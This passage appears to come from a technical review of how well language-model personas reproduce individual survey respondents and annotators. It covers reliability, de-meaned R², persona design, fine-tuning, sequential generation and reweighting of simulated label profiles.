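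This shows that a score of about 75 requires no information about individuals. The baseline is not a substitute for the models, however, because it requires human answers to the item it predicts, and the models often had none. Of the 52 studies in Ahn and colleagues' review that used simulated people and supported the practice, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six reported an average error or agreement, and none included an item-mean baseline.

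The models' predictions captured some differences between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, the de-meaned $R^2$ fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 repetitions. The de-meaned $R^2$ was higher on the election survey, at 10.8%, mostly because of party identification and ideology. The model explained 19% and 21% of the differences between people on these two items, respectively, but only 5% on political interest and 0.05% on patriotism.

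### Is the missing part only noise?

A de-meaned $R^2$ of 5% would be respectable if people answered mostly at random. We can test this explanation with Twin-2K-500 because its participants answered 88 of the questions again, typically about four weeks later. Ahn and colleagues used the 49 repeated items with ordered answer scales to split the variance in deviations into parts and estimate the size of each. The last two columns show how much of each stable part the model's predictions could explain, and how much the person's own earlier answers could.

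| | Share of variance in deviations | Explained by the model | Explained by the earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Stable view of the particular item | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

Noise therefore accounts for well under half of the variance. The stable share of 61.2% is the highest de-meaned $R^2$ any predictor could reach. The model reached about 9% of that maximum, so most of the variance it missed came from stable differences between annotators.

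The earlier answers explain only 58% of people's stable views because they also contain noise. If a single answer is 54.8 parts stable view and about 37.5 parts item-specific noise, we would expect it to explain 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, which is close to the observed 58%. The remaining 1.3 points of noise are shifts in a person's overall tendency between the two occasions.

Participants may have remembered some of their answers after four weeks, which would make the stable share too high. But even if half of the apparent stability came from memory, about 31% of the variance would still be stable, almost six times what the model explained.

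A more serious objection is that a stable opinion may still be unpredictable. Someone may dislike a particular joke for a reason that no questionnaire covers, so the 61.2% ceiling may be unreachable for any system that hasn't seen the person's answer to that item. To test how well the data behind the personas could predict answers, Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a simple linear method, on those data. It reached a de-meaned $R^2$ of 15.4% on Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% on the Megastudy, two to three times the language models' results. The regression had an advantage, since it learned from other participants' answers to the same item. The data evidently contain more predictive information than the language models used, but probably much less than would be needed to predict the full stable share.

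How much the model explained depended strongly on the topic. For ten questions about which policies people supported, it explained 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations through people's views of particular items, but only 0.4 points for the 29 items outside the policy task. Stable views made up a similar share in both sets, at 55.7% and 49.7%. A persona that records someone's politics can help predict their answer to a question about taxes, but it may not help at all with their response to a gambling problem.

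The figures for the Megastudy are less certain because its participants answered each item once. Ahn and colleagues assumed the stable share was 61.2%, as in Twin-2K-500, and on that assumption the model explained 9.0% of people's stable views. If the stable share were 40%, the same calculation would give about 16%.

A tired crowd worker who labels hundreds of comments could easily produce more noise than these participants, while a trained annotator with detailed guidelines could produce less. Even within Twin-2K-500, noise made up about 25% of the variance on the policy questions and 48% on the items outside the policy task. Researchers therefore can't assume the 61.2% applies to annotation and have to measure the stable share in each project.

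### What a richer persona adds

The Megastudy also directly tested how much personal information helps. Peng and colleagues preregistered 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. A full persona contained the person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. A demographic persona contained 14 attributes, and an empty persona contained no personal information.

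| | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between full and demographic personas was not statistically significant, but the correlation was higher for full personas. Peng and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each outcome, so it measures whether people with higher predicted answers actually gave higher answers. A correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variance, in line with the de-meaned $R^2$ of 4.4% for the same twins with the temperature set to zero. Even empty personas had a correlation of 0.080, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

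Correlation can improve without accuracy improving because the two measures are sensitive to different errors. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If a demographic persona predicts 3 for both, each prediction is off by one. If the full personas predict 3 and 5, each prediction is still off by one, but the two people are now in the right order.

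The full-persona twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic personas' answers and 0.252 from the answers of the people they were supposed to represent. So most of the extra 128,000 characters had little effect on the answers.

Researchers can correlate predicted and actual labels across people for one item, down a column of the label matrix, or across items for one person, along a row. A correlation across items can be high just because everybody rates threats as more toxic than jokes. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with each person's answers across items, while the averages of the other participants' answers reached 0.415. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues' much higher correlation for their interview-based agents was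 also computed across items.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same contrast with six other language models on Twin-2K-500. Correlations along rows were medium to large, but most correlations down columns were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random. In a separate test on personality questions, they used human data to correct the average answer to each item. This removed most of the errors in average personality scores but barely changed the correlations across people, as expected, because adding the same amount to everyone's answer leaves their order unchanged.

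More personal information can still help when it is closely related to the question. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated older Europeans' attitudes to retirement. Agents given about 175 of a respondent's survey answers reproduced more of the variety in human answers than agents given seven demographic attributes. In a replication of an earlier American study, only the agents given survey answers reproduced how three attitudes interact in predicting retirement savings. Those answers covered work, health and finances, so they may have contained item-related information that a general personality test lacks.

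### Fine-tuning can widen the spread and lose the individual

Developers can also train a model on human answers instead of adding more of them to the prompt. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their original versions. The last row shows how many percentage points of the variance in deviations each model explained through people's views of particular items.

| | Megastudy, before | Megastudy, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
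|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 63% | 93% | 58% | 72% |
| Correlation of the model's item means with the human ones | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Variance explained through views of particular items | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |

After fine-tuning, the answers varied more, but a larger share of the variation was misplaced. Concluding from the spread alone that the simulation had improved would be the same error as assuming that a simulation with the right label rates also reproduces individual annotators.

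The fine-tuned Megastudy model also followed instructions less well, and its item means were off by 20 points on average, compared with 9 before fine-tuning. Damage from the training may not explain its lower de-meaned $R^2$, however. Another version, which had to answer in a fixed format, had item means that were off by only 9.5 points, but its de-meaned $R^2$ was 1.85%, still below the original model's 3.05% at a similar temperature. Two models are too few to show that fine-tuning generally has this effect, and Twin-2K-500 does not report whose answers its model was trained on.

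SocSci210 shows that testing on familiar studies can overstate how well a model will do on new ones. A version of Socrates trained to predict the human answers directly had a de-meaned $R^2$ of 7.57% on the 170 studies in its training data and 0.73% on the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77% on the same two sets. With annotators, the equivalent precaution would be testing on new kinds of comments, not just new comments of the same kinds.

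### Random answers in a population of unnamed people

When simulated annotators don't correspond to individual people, researchers can't compute a de-meaned $R^2$, but they can still ask each simulated annotator the same question twice. Otherwise, they could mistake random answers for stable differences between annotators.

In this invented example, two equally large groups answer two yes/no items. One group favours yes on both items and the other favours no. The label rate is 50% for both items in every row.

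| | Correlation between the items | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Yes with probability 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 70% always say yes in one group and 30% in the other, independently for each item | 0.16 | 1 |

Suppose the first row is a simulation and the human correlation is 0.16. Making the answers more random, as in the second row, matches that correlation, but the simulated people then often contradict themselves when asked again. Giving each person a fixed opinion on each item, as in the third row, also matches it and makes the people perfectly consistent. With only one answer per person and item, we can't distinguish the second row from the third.

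Bang and colleagues found this problem when they tried to weaken the exaggerated correlations in their simulations of three US surveys. Party affiliation seems to be the main cause of those correlations. It explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real people's answers, and simulated members of the same party differed too little from one another.

The usual remedies are a higher temperature, an instruction that real people hold mixed views, or a backstory. To see what these do to consistency, Bang and colleagues computed the reliability of item $j$ across simulated people $r$ as

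$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_{rj}]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_{rj}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(x_{rj})\big]}.$$

The numerator is how much people's expected answers differ from one another, and the second term in the denominator is the average randomness within a person's answers. The result was then divided by the human test-retest correlation. One survey was well suited to this comparison because most of its 622 respondents answered the same 14 questions again after ten days.

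The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's results on that survey after Bang and colleagues matched the answer rates within each party to human rates.

| | Error in the correlations | Reliability relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographics only | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Backstory in the style of Argyle and colleagues | 1.51 | 0.33 |
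| Life story written by the model | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Life stories matched to respondents afterwards | 1.87 | 0.59 |

Every remedy except the last reduced the error in the correlations but also made the answers less consistent. With the remedies in this table, reliability was 33–59% of the human level. Simulated respondents crossed the scale's midpoint in 15–18% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real respondents. A researcher who surveyed the simulated population twice would therefore overestimate how much opinions had changed.

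The remedies only partly explain the low reliability, since demographic personas without any remedy had a reliability of 0.52. Reliability also depends on the model. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it was mostly between 0.85 and the human level, and the exception was again the set of life stories matched afterwards, at 0.61. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as reliable as people's with every type of persona.

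### Comparing simulations at the same reliability

A simulation with exaggerated correlations can reduce its error just by answering more randomly. Bang and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing all methods at the same reliability.

To do so, they varied how random each method's answers were. They made answers more random by raising the temperature, and less random by replacing the model's probabilities $p$ with values proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is below 1. With $\tau=0.15$, for instance, if one of two options has a probability of 60%, its probability rises to about 94%. For each method, they plotted the error in the correlations against reliability and read off the error at 90% of human reliability.

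Sharpening alone doesn't solve the problem. When Bang and colleagues sharpened Qwen's demographic and backstory personas to about human reliability, the error in the correlations rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. The personas answered consistently, but those from the same party mostly gave the same answers, because their descriptions contained little else to distinguish them.

### Latent-predisposition personas

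Bang and colleagues' own method gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party. It adds to the demographic description the person's level of political engagement (high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%) and how important they find each of six values, such as tradition, security and achievement. It also describes how the person's views on each issue compare with their party's. One simulated strong Democrat, for example, is noticeably more conservative on taxes than others with the same politics, but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

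The three additions are drawn at random and stay the same each time the person answers. Highly engaged personas are not described as deviating from their party. Those with medium engagement are described as about average for their party on 48% of issues, and those with low engagement on only 19%. This follows a long-standing political science finding that people who follow politics closely have more consistent ideologies. Bang and colleagues then sharpen the answers and adjust the answer rates to published totals, either for the whole population or within each party.

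The table gives the error in the correlations at 90% of human reliability, with answer rates matched within each party. The second survey is the General Social Survey, and the third covers federal spending.

| | Second human sample | Latent-predisposition personas | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Ten-day survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
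| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Spending survey, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Spending survey, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new personas had the lowest error in all six comparisons, although on the spending survey the intervals around the differences included zero for both models. They removed 18% to 66% of the amount by which the best other method's error exceeded that of the second human sample. For the other methods, no amount of sharpening reached the target reliability in 16 of the 36 combinations of method, survey and model.

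On the ten-day survey with Qwen, replacing the predispositions with hobbies and routines raised the error from 1.68 to 2.10 at the settings chosen for the method, so the result doesn't come from longer prompts. Removing only the deviations on particular issues raised the error to 1.85.

Several errors remain. Stated deviations didn't carry over to other issues, so a researcher has to name every issue the survey covers. When Bang and colleagues left veterans' care and taxes out of the description, simulated answers on these issues still correlated with the rest about 1.5 times as strongly as real people's answers did. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated deviation too broadly, to every question on the issue. With answer rates matched within parties, it did worse with the new personas (2.22) than with the best alternative (1.91). Gemma's new personas were too consistent and changed sides in only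 0.4% of cases. The simulated people also overreacted to news stories. In an experiment where the stories moved real opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, Qwen's new personas moved by 0.39 to 0.48, less than the 0.64 of plain demographic personas.

Most importantly, the predispositions are not those of any particular person. A simulated Democrat with conservative views on taxes may help make a population realistic, but she predicts a real Democrat's views on taxes no better than a random guess would. High reliability shows that a simulated person's opinions are stable, but not that they match those of the person the demographic profile describes.

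### A retest for simulated annotators

These results all come from surveys and experiments, but the same tests should work for annotation. Researchers would first ask a group of annotators to all label the same set of contested comments twice, a few weeks apart. Mixing the repeated comments with new ones makes the first answers harder to remember. If labelling the whole set again costs too much, everyone can repeat the same part of it.

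The simulated annotators would also label the block twice, with the same persona but in a new session that doesn't contain their first answers. If a system normally includes earlier labels in the prompt, the second round has to restart the sequence from the beginning. Otherwise the model can copy its first answers.

Repeating the identical prompt is an easy test, and it is uninformative at a temperature of zero, where the model should give the same answer every time. The second round should therefore also use different wording. Bang and colleagues reworded all 14 questions of the ten-day survey without changing their meaning, and every type of persona became less reliable. With Qwen, the latent-predisposition personas fell from 0.95 to 0.83 times human reliability at their chosen settings, while the other methods were at 0.32 to 0.44. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because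 the human respondents had seen the same wording twice.

In annotation, rewording a comment could change how toxic it is, so it is safer to vary only the instructions, the order of the answer options or, for preference data, the order of the two replies. Human annotators should get the same changes, since their answers may depend on them too.

For named annotators, researchers can report the de-meaned $R^2$ beside the stable share from the human retest, and accuracy beside the item-mean baseline's accuracy. For unnamed annotators, they should report reliability beside the error in the correlations, both relative to human annotators, and compare competing systems at the same reliability. Reliability above the human level isn't an improvement, because real annotators sometimes change their minds.

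The retest also makes it possible to estimate how strongly the stable parts of two labels go together. If noise on the two items is independent, their correlation is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Corr}(y_i,y_j)}{\sqrt{\rho_i\,\rho_j}},$$

where $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ are the reliabilities of the two items. In the example with two groups, the noisy simulation and the one with fixed opinions both had a correlation of 0.16. Dividing by reliability gives 1 for the noisy one, in which a person's group still determines the probability of every answer, and 0.16 for the one with fixed opinions.

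## Building a model that matches both label rates and joint patterns

Developers have four main ways to bring simulated annotators closer to human label rates and joint patterns, and can combine them.

| Method | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on single items | Label rates, overall and within groups | Links between one person's answers that the persona doesn't explain |
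| Answering in sequence, with earlier answers in the prompt | Missing links between answers | Wrong label rates |
| Changing individual answers afterwards | Label rates | Missing links, and random changes weaken existing ones |
| Reweighting complete profiles afterwards | Label rates, while keeping most of the links | Wrong links, or profiles that the model never produces |

A model fine-tuned on single items has the same limits as separate queries, so a developer who needs a joint pattern has to add at least one of the other methods.

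### Answering in sequence

A model that sees its earlier answers can in principle produce any joint pattern, because every distribution of complete profiles is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

But the model has to get those conditional probabilities right. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. They compared its predictions with linked answers from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Among men who said that traditional values described them well, Jev predicted that 16% would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did in the survey.

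In one three-question case, they gave Jev the share of people who owned investments and had it predict credit-card debt and car loans. They measured error as the share of the population whose combination of answers would have to change to match the survey. Answering in sequence reduced the error from 15.3% to 13.5%, but only 16.1% of the simulated population had both debts, compared with 28.0% of real respondents. In a case about race relations, answering in sequence increased the error from 23.1% to 30.7%.

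The order of the questions shouldn't matter if the conditional probabilities all describe one population. But when Wu and Xiao reversed the last two questions, the simulated population changed by 8.8% in the debt case and 11.9% in the race case. If two orders produce populations that differ by $D$, at least one of them must be wrong by $D/2$ or more, so developers can find some errors without human data. Agreement between orders doesn't prove accuracy, because answers generated separately come out the same in any order, and in the race case they were still 23.1% off.

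Order also matters when a model answers a whole questionnaire in one prompt. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gave 36 items to the same 1,141 personas several times. Up to 14% of personas changed their answer to an item when the order stayed the same, compared with up to 32% when the order was random.

Some links between a model's successive answers may have little to do with how people answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a yes or no as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Removing a single direction from the model's internal activations, the same one for all topics, eliminated at least 83% of the effect in all 22 models. Links that depend so heavily on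 one general mechanism could be too strong for some pairs of questions and have the wrong sign for others. Armstrong didn't compare the links with human data, so the size of any error is unknown.

People's real earlier answers are a better starting point for the model. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models answered one questionnaire using personas that contained real respondents' answers to another. The simulated correlations between questionnaires tracked the human ones at about 0.70 to 0.73 in three model families. This approach can extend the profiles of annotators who have already labelled something, but it can't create a population from demographics alone.

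### Two ways to correct the rates

Suppose 40% of simulated annotators flag both of two comments, 10% flag only the first, 10% flag only the second, and 40% flag neither. Each comment is then flagged by 50% of simulated annotators, but by 30% of human annotators.

One remedy is to correct each comment separately. A developer can change two fifths of the yeses on each comment to noes at random, much as Kumagae and Kaneko did when they calibrated their models. Someone who flagged both comments then has a $0.6^2=0.36$ probability of still flagging both, so the share who flag both falls from 40% to 14.4%. The smoother map that Bang and colleagues used gives the same result for yes/no items, because it multiplies everyone's probability of a yes by 0.6. On rating scales it probably preserves more of the joint pattern, since it can move answers to a neighbouring option.

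The other remedy keeps each simulated annotator's row intact but changes its weight. Survey researchers call this raking when they adjust the weights to match known totals. The choice of totals matters a great deal. Doudkin raked simulated panels to demographic totals, which changed their average error from 17.56 to 17.71 points in one answer format and from 10.64 to 10.60 in another. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, demographic weights raised the effective number of dimensions in Gemini's answers only from 5.03 to 5.14. Both results are expected, because demographic weights don't favor the more realistic of two simulated people with the same demographics.

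To correct label rates, the weights have to depend on the labels themselves. If $P$ is the model's original distribution of profiles, which serves as the proposal, the reweighted distribution is

$$Q(y)\propto P(y)\prod_j w_j(y_j),$$

with one factor for each possible label on each item. Among all distributions with the target rates, this is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the proposal, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$. Statisticians call it a projection.

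Such factors cancel out of the odds ratio, which is the share who flag both comments times the share who flag neither, divided by the product of the shares who flag only one. The proposal has an odds ratio of $0.4\times0.4/(0.1\times0.1)=16$. If $x$ is the new share who flag both, each comment has $0.3-x$ who flag only that one, and $0.4+x$ flag neither. So

$$\frac{x(0.4+x)}{(0.3-x)^2}=16,$$

which gives $x\approx0.210$.

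| | Proposal | Weight | Reweighted profiles | Each comment corrected separately | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag both | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.090 |
| Flag only the first | 0.100 | 0.896 | 0.090 | 0.156 | 0.210 |
| Flag only the second | 0.100 | 0.896 | 0.090 | 0.156 | 0.210 |
| Flag neither | 0.400 | 1.526 | 0.610 | 0.544 | 0.490 |
| Odds ratio | 16 | | 16 | 3.2 | 1 |

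The last three columns all have the correct label rates, but separate correction loses much of the association. Even reweighting changes the ordinary correlation slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57, because that measure also depends on the rates.

With many items, a computer finds the weights by iterative proportional fitting. It first multiplies the weight of everyone who flags comment 1 by 0.6 and everyone else's by 1.4. This brings comment 1 to the correct rate of 30% but leaves comment 2 at 38%. Correcting comment 2 the same way lowers comment 1 to 25.7%, so the computer keeps alternating until both are at 30%. As *Exponential convergence of general iterative proportional fitting procedures* (2025) explains, each step is itself a projection onto the distributions with one correct rate.

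### FullRespondent-LLM step by step

FullRespondent-LLM, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, combines single-item tuning, sequential answers and reweighting. It consists of two fine-tuned language models and a projection.

The rate model learns to predict the probability of each answer to one question at a time, given a respondent's background. To get target rates for a group, such as young women in one country, Huang and colleagues average its predictions over the backgrounds of that group's members. They use none of the test respondents' answers.

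The respondent model learns from complete questionnaires. It predicts each of a person's answers from their background and the answers they have already given, and the training loss adds up all of that person's questions:

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(y_{\pi_s}\mid x,\,y_{\pi_1},\dots,y_{\pi_{s-1}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the background and $\pi$ is a random order of the questions. The order is random so that the model doesn't learn just one sequence. The model generates 16 candidate questionnaires per respondent, each in a new order, with each answer conditioned on its own earlier answers. Using random orders averages over the inconsistencies among the model's conditional probabilities but doesn't remove them.

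In the last stage, Huang and colleagues pool the candidates within each group and reweight them until their rates match the rate model's targets. They then draw three complete questionnaires per respondent according to the weights, without editing any answers.

### Dependence error and rate error

The projection allows an exact split of the remaining error. Let $T$ be the human distribution of profiles, $t$ the true answer rates and $a$ the rates that the rate model predicts. Let $Q_t$ and $Q_a$ be the proposal after reweighting to those rates. Then

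$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|Q_a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|Q_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\|Q_a).$$

The dependence error $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|Q_t)$ would remain even if the rates were exactly right, so it comes from wrong links between answers. The rate error $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\|Q_a)$ comes from wrong target rates. The total error splits into these two parts because $\log(Q_t/Q_a)$ is a sum of one term per answer, so its average depends only on the answer rates, which are the same under $T$ and $Q_t$.

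Suppose that in the example 24% of real annotators flag both comments, 6% flag only the first, 6% flag only the second and 64% flag neither. The rate model predicts 35% for each comment instead of 30%. With natural logarithms, the dependence error is 0.014 and the rate error is 0.007, for a total of 0.021. The original proposal had an error of 0.117, so reweighting removed most of the error even with imperfect target rates. Reweighting increases the total error only if the predicted rates have a larger rate error than the proposal's own rates.

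The result requires that the proposal gives some probability to every profile found among people, and that both sets of rates lie strictly inside the range that reweighting can reach. A finite pool of candidates can't meet the first condition in practice, because 12 questions with six options each allow about 2.2 billion profiles. If the pool is missing even one human profile, the KL divergence is infinite.

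Huang and colleagues also derive an upper limit of $\|t-a\|^2/(2\mu)$ for the rate error. The limit further assumes that no weighted combination of answers has a variance below some positive number $\mu$ as the rates move from $a$ to $t$. If two comments nearly always get the same label, $\mu$ is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. If the predicted rates were 30% for one of those comments and 35% for the other, the projection would have to give large weights to the few profiles in which their labels differ.

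### Results on two surveys

Huang and colleagues used 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 about teachers' confidence in their work from TALIS, an international survey of teachers. For each survey, they tested the system on new questions, new countries and both at once. They did this with two language models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, for a total of 12 settings.

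The table shows Qwen's results on new questions in new countries. The errors in answer rates and combinations are Jensen–Shannon divergences. A combination is one person's set of answers to all questions on the same scale, such as the four about engaging students.

| | Values: rates | Values: Cronbach's alpha | Values: combinations | Teachers: rates | Teachers: Cronbach's alpha | Teachers: combinations |
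|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.078 | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.796 | 0.311 |
| Single-item tuning | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.776 | 0.159 |
| Sequential tuning | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

Single-item tuning matched the label rates but not the reliability. Sequential tuning, which always used the same question order, came much closer on reliability but matched the rates less well than single-item tuning in 11 of the 12 settings. FullRespondent-LLM had the lowest error on both alpha and combinations in all 12 settings.

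Sequential tuning matched combinations of answers less well than single-item tuning in all six settings on the values survey. Most scales there have only two questions, so there are fewer links between answers to capture, and errors in the rates also count as errors in the combinations. The teacher scales have four closely related questions, and sequential tuning did much better in all six settings there.

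Most of the advantage over sequential tuning came from how Huang and colleagues trained the respondent model. With Qwen on new value questions, sequential tuning had an error of 0.047 in the combinations, while the respondent model's candidates had an error of 0.028 before reweighting and 0.022 after. When Huang and colleagues reweighted to nearly exact rates from the test respondents, the error fell to 0.002, so the remaining error on short scales was mostly in the predicted rates. For combinations across two scales, correct rates reduced the error only from 0.060 to 0.020, so more of the dependence was wrong there.

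Huang and colleagues didn't compare their system with a Gaussian copula, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the most important baseline. A copula needs human answers to the same questions, so it wouldn't have worked on new ones. But for familiar questions in new countries, Huang and colleagues could have fitted one to data from the training countries. They could also have reweighted real questionnaires from those countries to match the predicted rates, without using a respondent model. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much the respondent model adds when the questions are familiar.

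### The pricing test

A shop's demand at a given price depends on whether its frequent customers are also the ones willing to pay it. Suppose half of all people buy a treat four times a month, the other half buy one once a month, and half of the whole group would pay $40. Monthly demand at $40 could then be anywhere from 0.5 treats per person, if only the infrequent buyers would pay that much, to 2, if only the frequent buyers would.

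Huang and colleagues used their own survey of such small purchases to test whether simulated customers lead to good decisions. They trained on 294 people, used 97 for development and kept 97 for the test. Each method generated attitudes, purchase frequency and the price range of the latest purchase. From these, they estimated the demand $D(p)$ at each price $p$, chose the price with the highest profit $(p-c)D(p)$ at unit cost $c$, and set the stock to the estimated demand at that price. They then used the test respondents' real answers to calculate the profit from that price and stock.

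At both costs tested, FullRespondent-LLM made the highest profit, but its lead over sequential tuning was small, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. The untuned model predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month at its chosen price of 300 yuan, but the real answers implied 0.317, which left about 880 unsold units per 1,000 customers.

The last price someone paid is also a poor measure of the most they would pay. Huang and colleagues calculated the results for these two costs afterwards, from predicted profits saved from an earlier run with a lower cost. The test shows how a wrong estimate of demand can lead to a bad decision, but it doesn't establish that FullRespondent-LLM makes better decisions than sequential tuning.

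### What annotators' labels would require

Nothing in FullRespondent-LLM is specific to surveys, so developers could try it on annotators. The rate model would be an ordinary soft-label model, and the respondent model would learn from each annotator's labels. But Huang and colleagues trained only on respondents who had answered every question, and annotators rarely label every item.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language with 262 to 10,958 annotators each. After filtering, annotators in each dataset had labelled an average of 13 to 50 items, at most about 3% of the dataset. The respondent model can still be trained on incomplete rows, since its loss can leave out missing labels. But a model trained on only 13 labels per person may not stay consistent over a block of a hundred comments.

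A better source is the larger part of DICES, the collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. According to *SimBench* (2025), it has 990 conversations, 173 raters and an average of 72 responses per question. If raters got conversations at random, each rated about 410 of them and any two conversations share about 30 raters. The dataset therefore has plenty of labels per person, but few people. When Huang and colleagues trained on only 1,000 respondents from the values survey, their system still had an error in alpha of 0.066, compared with 0.406 for single-item tuning.

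Reweighting also needs many more candidates when there are more items. If a few candidates carry most of the weight, the pool is worth less than its size, and its effective size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example with two comments, the effective size is 83% of the pool. In Huang and colleagues' test with 12 new value questions, it was 58%. If a model flags every comment half the time, the target rate is 60% and all labels are independent, the effective size shrinks by a factor of 1.04 with each comment.

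| Comments | Effective size of the pool |
|---|---|
| 12 | 62% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 350 | 0.0001% |

With 350 comments, reweighting even a million candidates would give an effective sample size of about one. Correlated labels would change the numbers, but reweighting will probably still fail on long blocks unless the respondent model's label rates are already close to the target rates. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) avoids this problem for demographic attributes by drawing new people directly from the target distribution instead of reweighting a fixed sample. A respondent model might get some of the same benefit by shifting its probabilities for each comment as it generates labels.

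The pool must also contain every label that has a positive target rate. With 16 candidates per respondent, the largest gap between target and achieved rates in the values survey was 0.13 percentage points, but with one candidate it was 19.5. Developers should report this gap. *SocioVerse* (2025) used the same fitting procedure to assemble simulated voters for US states. The procedure didn't converge in most cases, although 888 of 918 rates came within five points of their targets.

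If the comments already have a few human labels, developers can use the observed rates as targets instead of predicted rates, but the observed rates need smoothing, for instance by averaging them with the rate model's predictions. Without smoothing, when all five annotators let a comment pass, the target is 0, and reweighting to match it would remove every simulated annotator who flags the comment.

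Labels on new comments are probably harder to predict than answers to new survey questions. Huang and colleagues' new questions came from the same questionnaires as their training questions and used the same answer scales. Comments vary far more in subject and tone, and a respondent model has to use someone's labels on swearing to predict how they would label a kind of joke that nobody in the training data has seen.

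Existing work has tackled parts of the problem. Sarumi and colleagues generated individual labels from personas, but to study how well annotator models could learn from them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to give the label and explanation that a particular annotator, identified by a code, would give. Like a model with a separate head for each annotator, it doesn't carry over to new people. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines human ratings with imperfect persona ratings to estimate ratings for a different population of raters and conversations. It tests this on DICES and on PRISM, a set of conversations between people and chatbots, but its persona ratings are human ratings with errors added. Better estimates of this kind could supply target rates for the projection, but a model trained on linked profiles would still have to supply the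 links between labels.

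## Deciding what each level of matching allows one to claim

A developer might say that a feedback-trained model "reflects its raters", that it "behaves like a panel of raters" or that it "can stand in for this rater". Each claim needs different evidence. In the table below, a model passes a test if it does about as well as people on items it wasn't trained on and a baseline without the relevant information fails.

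| Test passed | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate over all items | The model flags about as many comments as its raters do | It flags the same comments |
| Majority label of each item | It usually sides with most of its raters | It reflects how divided they are |
| Label rates of each item | It "reflects its raters" as a group, one item at a time | It "behaves like a panel of raters" |
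| Correlations between items, at human reliability | Its simulated raters' labels on two items go together about as they do in people | Their complete answer profiles are human |
| Answer profiles, along with label rates and correlations | It "behaves like a panel of raters" on items of this kind | Any simulated rater corresponds to a real one |
| Labels of identified raters, one item at a time, beyond the item-mean baseline | It predicts how this rater differs from the average | One rater's predicted labels fit together |
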